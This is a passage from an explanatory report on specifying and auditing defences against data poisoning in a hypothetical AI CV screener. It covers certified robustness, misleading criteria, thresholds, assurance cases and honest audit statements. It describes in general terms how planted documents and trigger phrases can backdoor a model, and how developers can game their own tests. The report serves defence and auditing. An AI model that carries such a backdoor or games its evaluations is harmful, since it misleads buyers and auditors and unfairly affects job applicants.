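> The screener shall decide automatically only if the decision has a certified radius of at least 500 added documents, and shall refer every other CV to a person. On the test CVs, it shall refer at most 20% and judge at least 85% of the rest correctly.

The auditor could now certify that no set of 500 or fewer added documents could have changed any automatic decision. This guarantee covers attacks nobody has thought of, but only if the downloaded language model is clean and the proof's other assumptions hold. Without the limits of 20% and 85%, a screener could pass by referring every CV to a person.

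Meeting this requirement would take a lot of compute. If 80% of the voting models typically agree, a radius of 500 takes about 1,670 models, each trained on about 600 documents. Running them on 10,000 CVs a month would occupy an A100 chip for roughly 690 hours, almost the whole month. Models trained on so few documents might never reach 85% accuracy, in which case the developer couldn't meet the criterion however much compute it used.

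### Faults that make a criterion worthless

A percentage can mislead if nobody states what it is a percentage of. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2026) discusses a skin cancer app with a claimed accuracy of 99.8%. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well. A backdoored CV screener would likewise meet the requirement "poisoning shall change fewer than 1% of decisions" if the tester used ordinary CVs, because almost none contain the trigger. A limit on how many documents the attacker can poison should be a fixed number, because a percentage would allow more of them in a larger dataset.

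If a security goal doesn't specify the attacker, a developer can choose an easy one to test against. *Lost in Vagueness* compares two studies of disease detection in medical images. One tested its model against six kinds of deliberate attack, and the other tested whether a model trained on Chinese patients worked on American ones. Both are tests of robustness, but a hospital couldn't use either result to judge the risk examined in the other study. The developer of a screener could similarly report "robustness to corrupted data" after testing only random labelling mistakes.

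A developer that designs its own test can choose a phrase its filter already removes, or run the test twenty times and report the best ten results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, argues that auditors must be free to set their own metrics and success criteria. It also recommends fixing these, along with the questions, before anyone knows the results. The screener's tester could write down the phrases, the number of runs and the threshold, and give the developer a hash of that plan. The hash would keep the phrases hidden from the developer while letting it detect any later change to the plan.

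Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating a finding about one part as a finding about the whole. For example, a developer could present a certificate for the screener's fine-tuning data as a certificate for the screener, even though the downloaded model could still contain a backdoor. The same error can arise when the developer retrains the screener after the audit, or has the voting version audited but sells most customers a cheaper single model. In each case, the buyer draws the wrong conclusion from a certificate that may be mathematically correct.

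Some criteria require a test without requiring any particular result. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) matches the Act's requirements with methods for verifying them, and labels each method a control or a test. Its only entry under robustness to attacks is to "examine whether adversarial testing is conducted". The paper labels this a test, but a developer whose system failed every adversarial test could still satisfy it.

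### The dispute over fixed thresholds

Specialists disagree about whether standards should contain numbers such as "500 documents" or "1%". The main argument for numbers is that without them, an organization can conform by doing little more than completing its paperwork. *Lost in Vagueness* warns that very general standards could lead to superficial compliance. In *NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, a presentation of the US overlay project, Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025) described existing guidelines as often very high-level and saw a need for ones that assessors can apply consistently.

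Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that uniform accuracy thresholds cannot work. A melanoma detector that replaces check-ups by a dermatologist should be more accurate than dermatologists, but a lower accuracy may be enough if it only supplements visits to a general practitioner. The same model could therefore be accurate enough for one hospital but not another. The researchers expect the harmonised standards to help with procedure and leave the important choices to providers. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* likewise argues that general standards can't set meaningful thresholds for every sector, since a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis.

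Numbers in a standard also go out of date, because standards change more slowly than AI does. Brundage and colleagues raise this problem along with Goodhart's law, people's tendency to optimise for a measure once it becomes a target. If a standard published the exact style of CV that testers would plant, developers could build filters for that style and pass the test without making their systems any safer.

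A required certificate would also cost accuracy if the developer had to split the data, and applicants in rare professions would probably suffer most.

These objections are strong against prescribing one method or one tolerable level of harm for every system, but weaker against prescribing a minimum attacker strength for tests. The harm a buyer can tolerate depends on the system's use, while the number of pages an outsider can plant depends mostly on where the data comes from. A standard could therefore require developers who train on scraped text to test with at least 250 planted documents, which was enough for a simple backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. Each sector could then decide how many changed decisions are too many. The standard should treat 250 as a minimum for the test, not as a safe level of poisoning.

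### Thresholds that can change

One compromise is to let the provider choose the threshold but not to let it choose freely. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, turn the Act's "appropriate" level of robustness into a formula:

required pass rate = max(floor, claimed rate − tolerated drop)

The claimed rate comes from the provider's technical documentation, and the floor comes from a published benchmark or, once one exists, a harmonised standard. Suppose the screener's developer claims that 99.5% of rejected CVs stay rejected when someone adds the planted phrase. If the developer tolerates a drop of 0.5 points and the floor is 98%, the required rate is 99%. If the developer claims only 90%, the floor applies and the required rate is 98%. Without a floor, it would be 89.5%, so the developer could make the test easier by claiming less.

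Paul and Nandy's software stores all three numbers with their sources, so an assessor can challenge them. On two company systems, it reproduced all twelve findings of manual expert audits, and it cut the work for one audit from 72 hours to 18. Its robustness tests covered attacks on finished systems, such as malicious instructions hidden in inputs, but not poisoning. People would still have to agree on a minimum threshold for poisoning. Paul and Nandy also warn that a pass certifies only that a system meets the criteria someone encoded.

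Each sector could set its own minimum values. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* proposes that general standards define the tests and leave the targets to sector profiles. NIST's overlays could serve a similar purpose in the United States, because any interested group can write one and set values for an industry. An association of employers could write one for hiring software and set the value at 500 planted documents. It would also have to add the test, because the example controls that Pillitteri and Vassilev list against model poisoning cover matters such as access rights, integrity checks and suppliers, and none measures how a model behaves after training on poisoned data.

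To keep the tests up to date, the main text of a standard could require developers to test against the attacks in the latest version of a dated annex, which experts would revise every year. CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the draft of prEN 18282, already has a binding annex on AI-specific assets, so the format would allow one on attacks and thresholds. But each revised annex would probably need a new reference in the Official Journal before it created a legal presumption of conformity, and the attacks could change before then.

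*Lost in Vagueness* suggests a more frequently updated repository, in which the standards organisations would collect recommended tests and providers could propose new ones. But providers' proposals would be informative only, so a developer could ignore a new attack until the next official update. In the meantime, a buyer could write the new test into its contract.

### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system will work as intended in a stated setting. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) explains that the writer of an assurance case breaks the main claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each. The car industry's cybersecurity standard, ISO 21434, requires such arguments.

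The screener's main claim might be "No outsider who plants up to 500 documents can get weak CVs shortlisted." The developer could break it down like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Possible objection |
|---|---|---|
| The list of training documents is complete and accurate | Hashes, a public log entry and a sample of records | The training script also reads an unlisted folder |
| The listed documents produced the screener | A repeated training run | The developer altered the training code |
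| 500 planted documents do not create a working backdoor | Planted-poison tests or a certificate | The testers missed a more effective attack |
| The downloaded model has no backdoor | A valid signature and a scan without an alarm | The publisher trained it on poisoned pages |
| Customers use the version the auditor examined | The hash of the installed model | The screener retrains every week |

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) calls such objections "defeaters" and treats them as a sign that the argument is incomplete. A certificate would answer the objection to the third claim, and the auditor's own copy of the training code would answer the one to the second. The developer has no good answer to the objection to the fourth claim, so it should narrow the main claim to documents planted in its own fine-tuning data. The missing evidence would be much easier to overlook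 in an ordinary compliance file.

An assurance case still needs thresholds, since two auditors could disagree about whether ten tests are enough for the third claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes arguments from conformance among the types that safety cases use. If the developer supports the third claim by saying it follows a standard, the auditor has to ask what the standard required, which is the original problem.

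The case also has to change with the system. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* recommends updating it after retraining and specifying in writing, in advance, which changes require a new evaluation. For the screener, the developer could commit to running a new planted-poison test whenever it adds a data source or accumulates 250 new examples from recruiters' clicks.

### Wording a limited conclusion

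Brundage and colleagues want an audit report to give its scope and exclusions, the level of assurance, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them. They define four levels of assurance, none of which offers an absolute guarantee, and provide a sample conclusion for each. The sample for the lowest level begins "Within our three-week evaluation using API access, we found no evidence", so the reader knows how long the auditors looked and what access they had. At that level, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. At the second level, they rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves, such as by reproducing some of the company's tests.

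An audit at the lowest level would cost an estimated $300,000 to $600,000, too much for most small developers, but they can still word their conclusions the way such an audit would. A report that says "We found no backdoor" should name the method used and state how reliably it has detected known backdoors. No auditor could have enough evidence to conclude that "the screener is secure against data poisoning."

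The auditor also has to report what it could not see. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference if a company refuses access without a good reason. But if the publisher of a free model never answered the developer's email, it is fairer to list the model's training data as unverified. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* suggests that providers publish a list of what they have not yet tested, with a schedule for testing it.

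For a screener that passed the second version of the requirement, an honest statement could read:

> This statement covers only version 3.2 of the CV screener. We checked that the one million stored training documents match the hash the developer logged before training. We compared 300 randomly chosen source records with outside copies and found no errors. We repeated the training run and obtained an identical model. The downloaded language model matches its publisher's signed release. We tested the training procedure by planting 500 CVs in a copy of the data before filtering. The developer's usual contractors labelled them without knowing about the test. In ten training runs, our trigger phrase never changed more than four of 1,000 decisions. With the filters off and 2,000 planted CVs, the same attack succeeded. Ten runs cannot rule out an attack that succeeds in up to 26% of runs. We assumed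 that the downloaded language model contains no backdoor. Its publisher gave us no access to the training data. Our scanner found no backdoor, but it missed 5 of 41 known backdoors in published tests. We also assumed that attackers plant no more than 500 documents and use methods no more effective than ours. This statement lapses when the developer retrains the screener or changes its filters.

Few buyers will read all of that, and the developer will want a short summary for its website. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a company publish a summary and that the auditor confirm it is fair. For this screener, the auditor could accept "Resisted ten test attacks with 500 planted CVs each; starting model not verified for poisoning", but should reject any version that leaves out the statement about the starting model.
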